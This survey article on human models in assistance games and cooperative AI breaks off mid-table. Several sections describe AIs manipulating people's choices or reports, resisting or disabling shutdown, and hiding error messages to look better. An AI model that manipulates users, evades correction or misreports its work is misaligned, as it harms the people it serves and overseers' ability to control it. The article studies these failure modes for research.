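# The Dual Use of Human Models in Assistance Games and Cooperative AI

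## How a model of a person can serve both to help and to steer

A human model is any component of an AI system that predicts what a person will do, believe or want, given the situation and the system's own actions. Human models are central to research on assistance games and cooperative AI. In an assistance game, a person and an AI share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with people and with one another. An assistant must be able to anticipate people to be of much use to them, but predictions of how someone will react to each possible action can also be used to find the actions that would change what that person chooses or believes.

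To steer a person is to choose an action because of its predicted effect on what they believe, want or do. Steering can be good or bad. For example, a doctor steers a patient by vividly describing the risks of smoking so that the patient will quit. Manipulation means wrongful steering.

### What a human model contains

*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of human behaviour, represents behaviour as the probability of a response given the person's characteristics, some background knowledge and the context, which includes any intervention as well as the surroundings. If the intervention is the AI's own action, the AI can vary that term to predict how the person would respond to each action available to it. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), which proposes design principles for humanlike robots, says explicitly that a robot should have this ability. It should predict what people will do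 if it stays passive and how their behaviour would change under each action it is considering.

One way to build such a model is to fit a large predictor to records of behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) presents Centaur, an existing language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, which predicts a person's withheld answers from the rest of that person's record. Its mean accuracy on people absent from the training data was 0.522, against 0.389 to 0.425 for the comparison models. On four kinds of questionnaire excluded from its training for this task, accuracy fell to 0.391, still higher than that of the other models. Such predictions are often wrong, but even a small average effect on many people's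 choices can be very valuable to someone who wants to influence them.

Unlike a predictor of this kind, an assistant has to represent what a person wants, because it must act on their wishes in situations where nobody has yet watched them choose.

### From behaviour to values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has states (ways the world can be), actions, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, and a discount factor often makes later reward count for less. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Planning is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward under a given reward function.

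Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* introduced the first algorithms for this in 2000. The approach is attractive partly because a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a list of past actions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses driving as an example. Nobody can write down every behaviour a good driver shows and give each a weight, but a program can estimate the weights from recordings of people driving. A robot must still treat the inferred reward as belonging to the person it observed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works on assistance games, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a robot which watched someone's morning routine and naively optimized the inferred reward would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A useful robot would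 instead make the coffee while the person washes.

Ng and Russell's method assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, but many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. If someone picks option A over option B, every reward function that values A at least as highly as B fits, including one that assigns zero to everything. Ng and Russell therefore added tie-breakers that favour rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and small rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. Assuming optimality also makes the method sensitive to inconsistent choices. If the person picks A on nine mornings and B on the tenth, only rewards that value A and B equally still fit.

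### One formula, read in two directions

Most later work allows for mistakes by treating people as Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. For two options with values r(A) and r(B):

P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person nearly always takes the best option. In decisions with several steps, the long-run value of an action replaces r. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula as the maximum-entropy (least committal) distribution over the choices of someone who on average does almost as well as possible. They also show that it applies widely. For example, a person who switches a robot off has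 implicitly chosen that over letting it continue, so the robot can treat being switched off as evidence about its plan.

Suppose a person values A at 2 and B at 1, and β is 1. The chance of choosing A is e² / (e² + e), or about 73%, which leaves 27% for B.

An AI that does not know the person's values can use the formula to infer them from the person's choices. For example, it may start with two hypotheses, "prefers A" (A is worth 2 and B is worth 1) and "prefers B" (the same values swapped), at 50% each. The person then picks A. That choice had a 73% chance under "prefers A" and a 27% chance under "prefers B", so by Bayes' rule the probability of "prefers A" rises to 73%. A second choice of A would raise it to 88%.

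The AI can also use the formula to predict choices from values. Suppose it controls how the options appear, and some presentation, such as a "recommended" badge, adds 2 to the apparent value of B. To the person who prefers A, B now appears to be worth 3 and A 2, so the chance of choosing B rises from 27% to 73%. The person's actual values are still 2 for A and 1 for B, so the expected value of what they end up with falls from 1.73 to 1.27.

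Economists have a model with much the same structure. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, give each product an underlying utility u and a boost v that applies only when a shop displays, endorses or recommends it. In AI research, *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) notes that inverting a model that predicts behaviour from a reward lets a program infer the reward from behaviour.

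### Reading a choice that the display has influenced

Now put the two directions together. The AI has shown B with the badge, and it wants to learn from what the person does.

| Display | Person picks | Chance if "prefers A" | Chance if "prefers B" | Resulting probability of "prefers A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Neutral | B | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| Badge on B | A | 27% | 5% | 85% |
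| Badge on B | B | 73% | 95% | 43% |

If a person chooses B, an AI that ignores the badge puts the probability that they prefer B at 73%. The correct figure is 57%, because most people who prefer A would also have chosen B. Choosing A despite the badge is stronger evidence, and the probability that the person prefers A is then 85% rather than 73%. To get these numbers right, the AI has to account for the badge adding 2, and it can use the same information to steer the person towards B. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a practical example of the error, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, observes that they buy the product, and naively infers that they really like it.

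An AI can sometimes avoid the difficulty by presenting options neutrally, but in many settings one option has to be the default or come first in the list. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) imagine an internet company whose customers must either opt in to the use of their data or opt out of it. Under opt-in 40% give permission, and under opt-out 65% do. If making an option the default can only make people more likely to choose it, then the 40% who opted in want to share their data and the 35% who opted out do not. The remaining 25% go along with whichever default they are given, so their preferences are unknown, and true support for sharing could be anywhere from 40% to 65%. Goldin and Reck conclude that narrowing this range requires knowing how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to framing.

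Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, infer some of that knowledge from how fast people answer. Their method assumes that people decide more slowly the closer they are to indifference, and that an indifferent person accepts the default equally fast whichever option it favours. They tested it in an online experiment that asked about 600 people whether they intended to get a COVID-19 vaccine. The share who intended to stay unvaccinated was 34.2% when that was the default, 30.3% when vaccination was the default, and 33.5% with no default. Using only the two groups given a default, their method estimated the no-default share at 33.8%, closer than simple averaging (32.3%) or Goldin and Reck's method (31.5%). All these gaps are small for a sample of that size. When they redrew the sample 5,000 times, their estimate was the closest of the three in 57% of the draws.

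They then used the estimate to choose the default that more of the people swayed by defaults truly want. On these data, that default was to leave people unvaccinated. A health agency that just wanted more vaccinations would need only to compare 34.2% with 30.3% and make vaccination the default. Likewise, in the A/B case, pushing people towards B requires only a prediction of how they respond to the badge, whereas helping them also requires an estimate of what they value.

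Presentation is only part of what connects a person's values to their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" for the whole rule, biases included, that turns a person's reward function into a policy. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Someone who picks A 73% of the time may be a fairly sensible person who prefers A, or a person who prefers B but usually picks the option they like less (β = −1). They argue that a preference for simple explanations does not settle which is right, because flipping both the planner and the reward gives an explanation about as simple as the original. An AI therefore needs some assumptions about human rationality that it cannot get from observation.

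Common assumptions about human behavior are wrong in known ways. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that real people are far more complicated than any of the standard models, including Boltzmann rationality. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational made the inferred reward much less accurate than the biases themselves did. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked to a nearby reward because the better one was too far off to see. Assuming this person was Boltzmann-rational would imply that the nearby reward was nearly as good. Anyone who wants to build a more helpful assistant therefore has reason to give it a more accurate account of human error, but the same account could also be used to exploit those errors more effectively.

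### Choosing actions by their predicted effects

Whatever the AI is for, its decision has the same general form. For each available action a, the human model gives a probability for each response y, and the AI picks the action with the highest expected value:

best action = the a that maximizes Σ P(y | a) · U(a, y)

The sum runs over the possible responses, and U is whatever the designers have told the AI to value. If U is 1 when the person takes B and 0 otherwise, the AI puts the badge on B, because that gives an expected value of 0.73 rather than 0.27. Suppose instead that U is the person's own value and the AI knows the person prefers A. A neutral display then has an expected value of 1.73, while a badge on A raises the chance of A to 95% and the expected value to 1.95. The AI therefore steers again, this time in the person's favour.

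Uncertainty about the person's values restrains the AI, but perhaps less than one would hope. When "prefers A" and "prefers B" are equally likely, a badge on A has an expected value of only 1.61, which is lower than the neutral display's. The badge becomes the better option once the probability of "prefers A" passes about 68%. Seeing the person choose A once raises that probability to 73%, which is enough for this well-meaning AI to start pushing them toward A.

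Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *User manipulation* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a default incentive to optimize its programmers or users if achieving any of its goals involves them. For example, an AGI that takes instructions will, unless its designers prevent it, forecast more success in futures where the instructions are easier. *User maximization* (Yudkowsky, 2016) traces this incentive to the formula the AI maximizes. If the formula contains the user's response as a variable, "you've just told the AI to optimize the user".

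The A/B example shows this if we also assume that the AI succeeds 60% of the time when the person asks for A and 90% of the time when the person asks for B, and that U is 1 when it carries out the request and 0 otherwise. It then succeeds 68% of the time with a neutral display and 82% of the time with a badge on B. An ideal maximizer of U would therefore show the badge, almost by definition, even though nobody asked it to persuade anyone and it tries to carry out every request. The example does not settle how strong this incentive is in a particular product, or whether a system that people have trained, rather than specified by formula, maximizes anything so cleanly.

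### What a restriction could target

People who want the help without the steering could restrict whether the AI has a human model, whether it uses the model to interpret behaviour, or whether it optimizes over the model's predictions.

Without a model of how the badge works, the AI cannot set out to exploit it. The AI also misreads every choice made under a badge, estimating 73% where the true figure is 57%. A partial restriction would limit what the model covers. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) accepts that someone could misuse models that predict human choices, but considers the risk limited because its own models learned only from abstract laboratory tasks.

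Forbidding interpretation looks like the worst trade-off of the three. An AI that may predict a person's choices but may not infer values from them can still maximize sales of B, because that calculation doesn't use what the person wants. But it could no longer learn that the person prefers A, even by asking, because in Jeon and colleagues' scheme an answer to a question is also a choice that must be interpreted.

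The remaining option is to restrict optimization. The AI could use its estimate that the badge adds 2 to interpret what people do, but leave it out of the calculation when deciding what to display. For instance, it could place the badge by coin toss and use the table above to interpret the result. In Yudkowsky's terms, the AI treats the user's response as a constant outside the formula. The drawback is that such an AI plans as though the person will choose A with the same probability whatever is on the screen. It therefore has no reason to favour the display that sells B, or to fix a display that leads people to pick B by mistake.

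## Assistance games and the assistant that plans around a person's choices

In the examples so far, a person made a single choice, and the AI either interpreted it or influenced it. Assistance games cover longer interactions in which the AI does both and the person knows the AI is learning from them.

### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by the following parts:

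- a set of world states s
- a set of actions for the person (a_H) and another for the AI (a_R)
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both actions
- a set of possible reward parameters θ
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- a probability distribution over the first state and θ, and a discount factor γ

The game begins with a random draw of the first state and θ. Only the person learns the value of θ, which stays fixed throughout the game, but the person and the AI both know the distribution it came from. At every step, both see the state, act, and see what the other did. They share the reward R, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

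Alan Fern and colleagues published an earlier model of this kind, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which the person's goal is an unobserved part of the state. The AI helps the person while inferring it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that Fern's model treats the person as part of the environment. Their own game makes the person a second decision-maker, who can choose an action partly for what the AI will learn from it.

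### From a game to a plan

Games in which the players hold different private information are usually very hard to solve. This one is easier because θ is the only private information. The proof uses a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the AI an action and gives the person a rule, such as "fill the kettle if you want tea, and otherwise sit down". This turns the game into a planning problem with a single decision-maker who sees only part of the state, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has an optimal solution in which the AI's policy depends only on the state of the world and the AI's belief, meaning the probability it currently gives to each θ. The person's policy depends only on these and θ.

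With 5 possible actions and 10 possible values of θ, the coordinator still has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, rules to choose from. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to search this exponentially large set by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Their method also works for people who are not perfectly rational.

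Now suppose the AI takes the person's policy as given. Write π_H(a_H | s, θ) for the probability that a person with parameter θ does a_H in state s. This is the AI's human model. When the AI sees the person act, it updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ)

When it plans, it gives each of its own actions the value

Q(s, b, a_R) = Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H | s, θ) · [R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E V(s′, b′)]

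where V(s′, b′) is the value of carrying on from the next state with the updated belief. The human model therefore enters the plan twice. It says how likely each response is, and, through b′, what the AI would learn from that response. The AI's action also helps determine s′, and the person's next choice depends on s′. Maximizing Q can therefore mean steering the person, as with the "recommended" badge.

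The shared reward removes some bad incentives. The AI cannot gain by changing θ, which is fixed, or by making a bad result look good, since the reward depends on the result and not on the person's approval of it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that assistance games avoid the incentive to deceive that comes from training an AI on people's ratings. That seems right for deception aimed at winning a good rating, but the AI still has reason to steer people towards whatever it calculates is best for them.

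### Why the person teaches and the AI learns

Teaching emerges because the person gets more reward when the AI understands them, even though the reward function has no term for teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The AI then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

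Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. An AI that assumes people act this way would conclude that θ is below 0.5, take the average (0.25), and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they get only 1.00 on their own turn, but the AI concludes that they care about both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own turn but gains 4.1 on the AI's turn. The same reasoning applies for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55).

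An AI that expects people to act as if it were not there therefore gives them a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A demonstrator who just maximized reward went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the AI learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who took the AI's learning into account visited several good spots, and the AI then did better on all three measures. Teaching worked best when the AI expected the demonstrator to be moderately reliable. An AI that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfection could not distinguish between the many reward functions that would produce the same path.

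No real people took part in that experiment. The optimal pair of policies also requires the two players to agree on a strategy beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is infeasible in reality. In practice, an assistant has to guess whether the person is teaching it or simply doing the task.

### When an AI lets itself be switched off

The best-known result about assistance games comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a single decision. An AI is considering an action worth U to a person, and only the person knows U. The AI can act immediately, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it, which yields U, or press the off switch, which yields 0.

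Let π_H(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The AI's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π_H(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the better choice between acting immediately and switching off, and it is more whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the AI gives a 60% chance to U = 10 and a 40% chance to U = −10, acting immediately is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person stops the action when U = −10.

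If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which still beats acting as long as e is below 40%. If the AI is instead 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10e, so the AI waits only if e is below 10%. In this symmetrical example, the AI defers exactly when the person is less likely to be wrong than the AI is.

This can be a reason not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger a big red off switch. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler has little idea. For an AI whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

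Δ = σ² · E[π_H′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

The first term is larger when the AI is more uncertain and when the person's permission responds more strongly to U. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

Deference here depends on a human model that connects the person's decision to U. If the AI instead treats the off switch as having a fixed probability of being pressed, like the chance of a lightning strike, then either acting or switching itself off is always at least as good as waiting. An AI that didn't understand why people press off switches would therefore lack this reason to leave one working.

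Making the AI more uncertain about U makes it more deferential, but also worse at choosing what to propose. In the simulations, this drawback grew with the number of actions the AI had to choose from. The result also assumes that the off switch is the AI's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there were other sources, the AI might disable the switch, learn about U elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

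### When the AI's model is wrong

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects that these results rely on the AI having an accurate model. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and an incorrigible AI resists correction.) Carey analyses a programming mistake that reverses the sign of the AI's reward function. When someone orders a shutdown, such an AI could correctly infer a θ under which continuing would be harmful, but its reward function would score the harm as a benefit, so it would carry on.

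The mistake here is in what the AI computes from θ, not in its predictions of human behaviour, but Carey argues that many other kinds of modelling error could have similar effects. One proposed safeguard checks whether the model has accurately predicted people's requests so far. Carey replies that programmers may get other parts of the model wrong too, and that a system which guards against some errors stays incorrigible with respect to the rest.

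*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, deals more directly with errors about people. They prove that a robot will disobey even a person's first order if no θ it considers possible would make that order the best one. For example, a delivery robot that allows for preferences about speed and cost, but not about noise, would disobey an order to take a slower, more expensive route to avoid disturbing a hospital. They also show that being wrong about how rational the person is does not affect a robot that acts on the single most likely θ, but does change the behaviour of the otherwise optimal robot.

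In the off-switch example, an AI that is 90% sure its action is right defers to someone who errs 5% of the time. If it wrongly believes they err 20% of the time, it goes ahead without asking.

### Distorting a report and then decoding it

The errors above lead an AI to ignore a person. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give an example of an AI that interferes with what a person says because it is confident it can work out what they meant.

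An operator has preference 0, 1 or 2, each equally likely, and the AI has three matching actions, where action 0 is to shut down. The AI can manipulate the operator before they report their preference. The operator reports truthfully unless manipulated, in which case they report the next number up, with 2 becoming 0. Carey and Everitt also consider a second kind of operator, for whom manipulation shifts the report by two places instead of one.

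Their expected values are consistent with a payoff of 0 if the AI shuts down, 1 if it takes action 1 or 2 and the operator wanted that action, and −1 if it takes either action and the operator did not want it. An AI that manipulates and expects a shift of one place will subtract one from whatever it hears.

| True preference | No manipulation: report, action, payoff | Shift of one, as expected | Shift of two, not expected |
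|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, −1 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0, 2, −1 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Average payoff | 2/3 | 2/3 | −2/3 |

If the AI's model is right, the AI loses nothing by distorting the report, because it can undo the distortion exactly. Even a small side benefit then makes manipulation the best policy. Carey and Everitt's example includes such a benefit; suppose it is 0.1. Manipulating and decoding then yields 0.77 if the model is right and −0.57 if it is wrong, compared with 0.67 for leaving the operator alone. The AI should therefore manipulate if it is more than 92.5% confident in its model. Carey and Everitt describe the AI as manipulating as soon as it thinks one kind of operator is more likely than the other, but with these values it would need to be much more confident.

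If the AI is wrong, the operator does worse than if the AI had shut down. The AI shuts down when the operator wants action 2 (bottom row of the table) and takes action 1 when the operator wants it to shut down (top row). The policy of not manipulating the operator and doing what they say yields a payoff of 2/3 with either kind of operator, and the AI can follow it without knowing anything about how manipulation works.

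One reply is that people dislike being manipulated, so a correct reward function would turn the bonus into a penalty. That would fix this example, but the AI would also have to be right about how much the person minds and which of its actions count as manipulation.

Carey and Everitt prove that an assistance-game AI will shut down whenever it should if it can tell from its observations what the person values, controls whether it shuts down, knows what the person has seen, and deals with someone who never requests a needless shutdown. They also propose an algorithm with three explicit constraints: the AI must obey shutdown requests, make sure the person requests shutdown when it is needed, and never let shutting down become harmful. They acknowledge that checking the last two constraints directly would require the person's true utility function, and an AI that had this function would need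 instructions much less.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for very small problems, typically with about ten possible values of θ. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person is building a particular house, and an AI helps without being told what it looks like. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct block placed or removed adds 1 point, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

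Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common trial-and-error learning algorithm. It barely helped, apparently because the assistant was usually wrong at first and so learned to do almost nothing. The best PPO assistant built about 7% of the house. It earned points only for blocks it placed itself, and they warn that such a reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so it could build the house itself.

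The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. Simulating an assistance game requires knowing what the person will do next and what they want, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. The network also suggests promising actions and estimates how well things will go from a given point. During planning, the program tries an action, draws the person's response from its predictions, scores the result by averaging over the houses the person might have in mind, and repeats this for later steps. This search implements the Q formula, using predicted human choices at every step.

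AssistanceZero built 27% of the house when working with a simulated person. The simulated person had to place or remove 158 blocks instead of 200, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%.

Training also requires a model to play the part of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two of them simply learned to build the house as well as they could, one using PPO and the other AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people playing 18 sessions in total. The last three combined imitation with planning, so that they pursued the goal in a humanlike way. (The versions within each group of three differed in which recordings they learned from.)

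| Human model | Prediction error on people building alone (lower is better) | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation (3 models) | 1.89 to 2.13 | 30% to 41% |
| Imitation with planning (3 models) | 1.98 to 2.25 | 66% to 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

They trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight. The models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants, and the PPO and AlphaZero models produced the worst. The PPO model is roughly Boltzmann-rational, so this is evidence against relying on that assumption in practice. Predicting individual actions well was not enough. The most accurate predictor was a pure imitator, but its small errors accumulated and it built much more slowly than people do.

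The team then tested the assistant on 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, as when someone removed one or two wrong blocks and it would then remove others like them.

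This is good evidence that planning with a realistic human model makes an assistant more useful, at least for this kind of task. The study could not show much about steering, because the participants worked from a blueprint and nothing the assistant did could change which house they were supposed to build.

### Learning to work together over many rounds

AssistanceZero learned from a fixed model of the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the person and the assistant are both still learning. In each round, the person has a preference θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then see the reward.

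The aim is to do nearly as well as the best fixed pair of policies, but there are too many pairs to try them all. With 10 preferences and 10 actions each, there are 10²⁰. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both players that earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's total reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, but cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. This falls to about 100 times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a change of strategy. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 63% unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most experts believe is false.

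The assistant's algorithm needs no explicit human model, only the assistant's possible actions and the reward after each round. But in many real tasks the assistant can't observe how well the outcome suited the person, which is the main reason for inferring preferences. The person also has to follow a demanding algorithm, working out a good joint strategy from all their past preferences and then playing their half of it.

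The guarantee allows preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, so their guarantee offers little reassurance about an assistant that changes what people want.

### Making one action count

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a robot that seems sensible can leave a person with no way to correct it. A person and a robot are building a shape from blocks and have stacked two so far. The "wide" shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

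Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially thinks this is only 20% likely. The person puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people act as if they were alone. Someone acting that way would always make this move if they wanted the wide shape, and would make it half the time if they wanted the tall one. The probability of "wide" therefore rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The robot still thinks "tall" is more likely and puts the last block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have finished the tall shape by adding one at the side, so the person gets the tall shape either way. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability of "wide" is below one third, however rational the robot assumes the person is.

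Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is for the robot to assume that the person has anticipated this. A person who expects the simpler robot, and knows that it occasionally makes mistakes, does better to put their block on top if they want the tall shape, because the robot can then infer their goal with certainty. With the robot's β set to 1, the top is worth 1.76 to them on average and the side 1.32. Someone who wants the wide shape does better to choose the side, which is worth 0.68 to them, against −0.24 for the top. A robot that reasons this far can therefore take a block at the side as a clear sign that the person wants the wide shape, and finish it.

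The paper proves that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the person. The solution is also fast to compute. The proof assumes players are perfectly rational in the limit, and the paper tests the method only in a simulation of the block task.

The robot's new interpretation depends on people choosing their actions as signals. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape, and everyone builds as if they were alone. The simpler robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The new robot is right only 60% of the time, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side and end up with the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that others have raised this kind of concern, but argue that their robot is more responsive to what people do even if its model of them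 is inaccurate. In the block task, anyone who learns how it interprets their actions can get either shape. With the simpler robot, someone who wants the wide shape cannot get it even if they understand how the robot works.

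## Why a well-meaning assistant may withhold information

In the assistance games described so far, the person and the AI both see the whole state of the world. In practice, each usually sees only part of it. An assistant that searches the web reads pages its user never opens, and the user knows things about their own work that the assistant does not. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that under these conditions, an AI with exactly the same goals as the person can still have an incentive to control what that person sees.

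A partially observable assistance game adds to the basic game a set of possible observations for each player and a rule O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A), which gives the probability that the person observes o_H and the AI observes o_A after both act and the world reaches state s′. Each player's policy now depends on what that player has seen and done so far. Because the AI's action a_R (written a_A here) is an input to O, it can affect what the person sees as well as what happens.

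The result is surprising because extra information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker acting alone, who can always ignore it. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) describes a classical result that extends this to teams. If everyone has the same goal, sharing more information harms nobody, so no member has a reason to withhold or distort it.

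### What counts as interference

One signal is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first alone, adding random noise if necessary. For example, anyone who knows the exact temperature can describe it as "warm" or "cold", but cannot recover the exact temperature from that word alone.

An action is observation-interfering if the AI could take another action that has the same effects on the world and on immediate reward but gives the person a strictly more informative signal. Because the effects must be the same, the definition excludes cases where the AI leaves someone less informed in order to do something more useful.

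Often the AI has no reason to interfere. Suppose it is installing CUDA, software for running computations on graphics chips, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. With error logging off, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person should skip it and get 0. With logging on, the person runs it only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The AI therefore does best by turning logging on, even though this exposes its failures.

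Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) conclude in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when those people see only part of what happened, this training can favour an AI that makes its performance look better than it is, for instance by hiding error messages.

Emmons and colleagues prove that the installation example is typical of a class of games. If the AI has no private information, meaning that the person's observations always reveal what the AI has observed, then some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. Given an optimal pair in which the AI does interfere, we can replace each interfering action with its more informative counterpart. The person can ignore the extra information and act exactly as before, so the new pair is also optimal.

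### When the AI knows something the person does not

Private information changes this. In another example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some work with the other software on the machine. The AI knows which ones are compatible, but it can affect the person's choice only by removing versions from the list. The person then picks a version, which is worth 1 if it is available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

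The AI's best policy is to remove every incompatible version from the list. In the formal version of the example, all combinations with at least one working version are equally likely, and filtering the list raises the person's chance of choosing a working version from about 53% to 100%. Of the AI's 1,024 ways to edit the list, all except leaving it unchanged count as interference. Every optimal pair of policies requires some interference. The person can install any version left on the list without understanding what the AI is doing.

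Whether the filter deprives the person of information depends on what they know about it. If they know only that the AI has removed some versions, they have less information than the full list would give them. If they know that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, the filtered list also shows them which versions are compatible, which the full list would not. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition of interference that compares whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy, with the same effects on the world and on reward, would give more information to a person who knows which policy the AI follows.

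They prove that every game has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the AI does not interfere in this second sense. In one of their examples, a display shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold, and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. An AI could overwrite this number with its own estimate of the temperature. Each overwrite destroys the original signal, but the policy as a whole gives the person more information. The second definition also covers omissions. If the AI knows that a door is locked and the person does not, it could reveal this by visibly trying the handle, with no downside, so not doing so can count as interference.

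The AI also doesn't need to take interfering actions if it can tell the person everything it has observed. In the CUDA example, it could leave the list intact and say which versions work. Pooling information also reduces finding an optimal pair to a single-planner problem, as in the basic game, which is probably easier to solve. But reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them, so an assistant that has read thousands of pages cannot usefully repeat them all.

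Private information also weakens the off-switch result, in which an AI never loses by waiting for a rational person's permission. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which operating system they have, and only the AI knows which kind of deletion code it has. The four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

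| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
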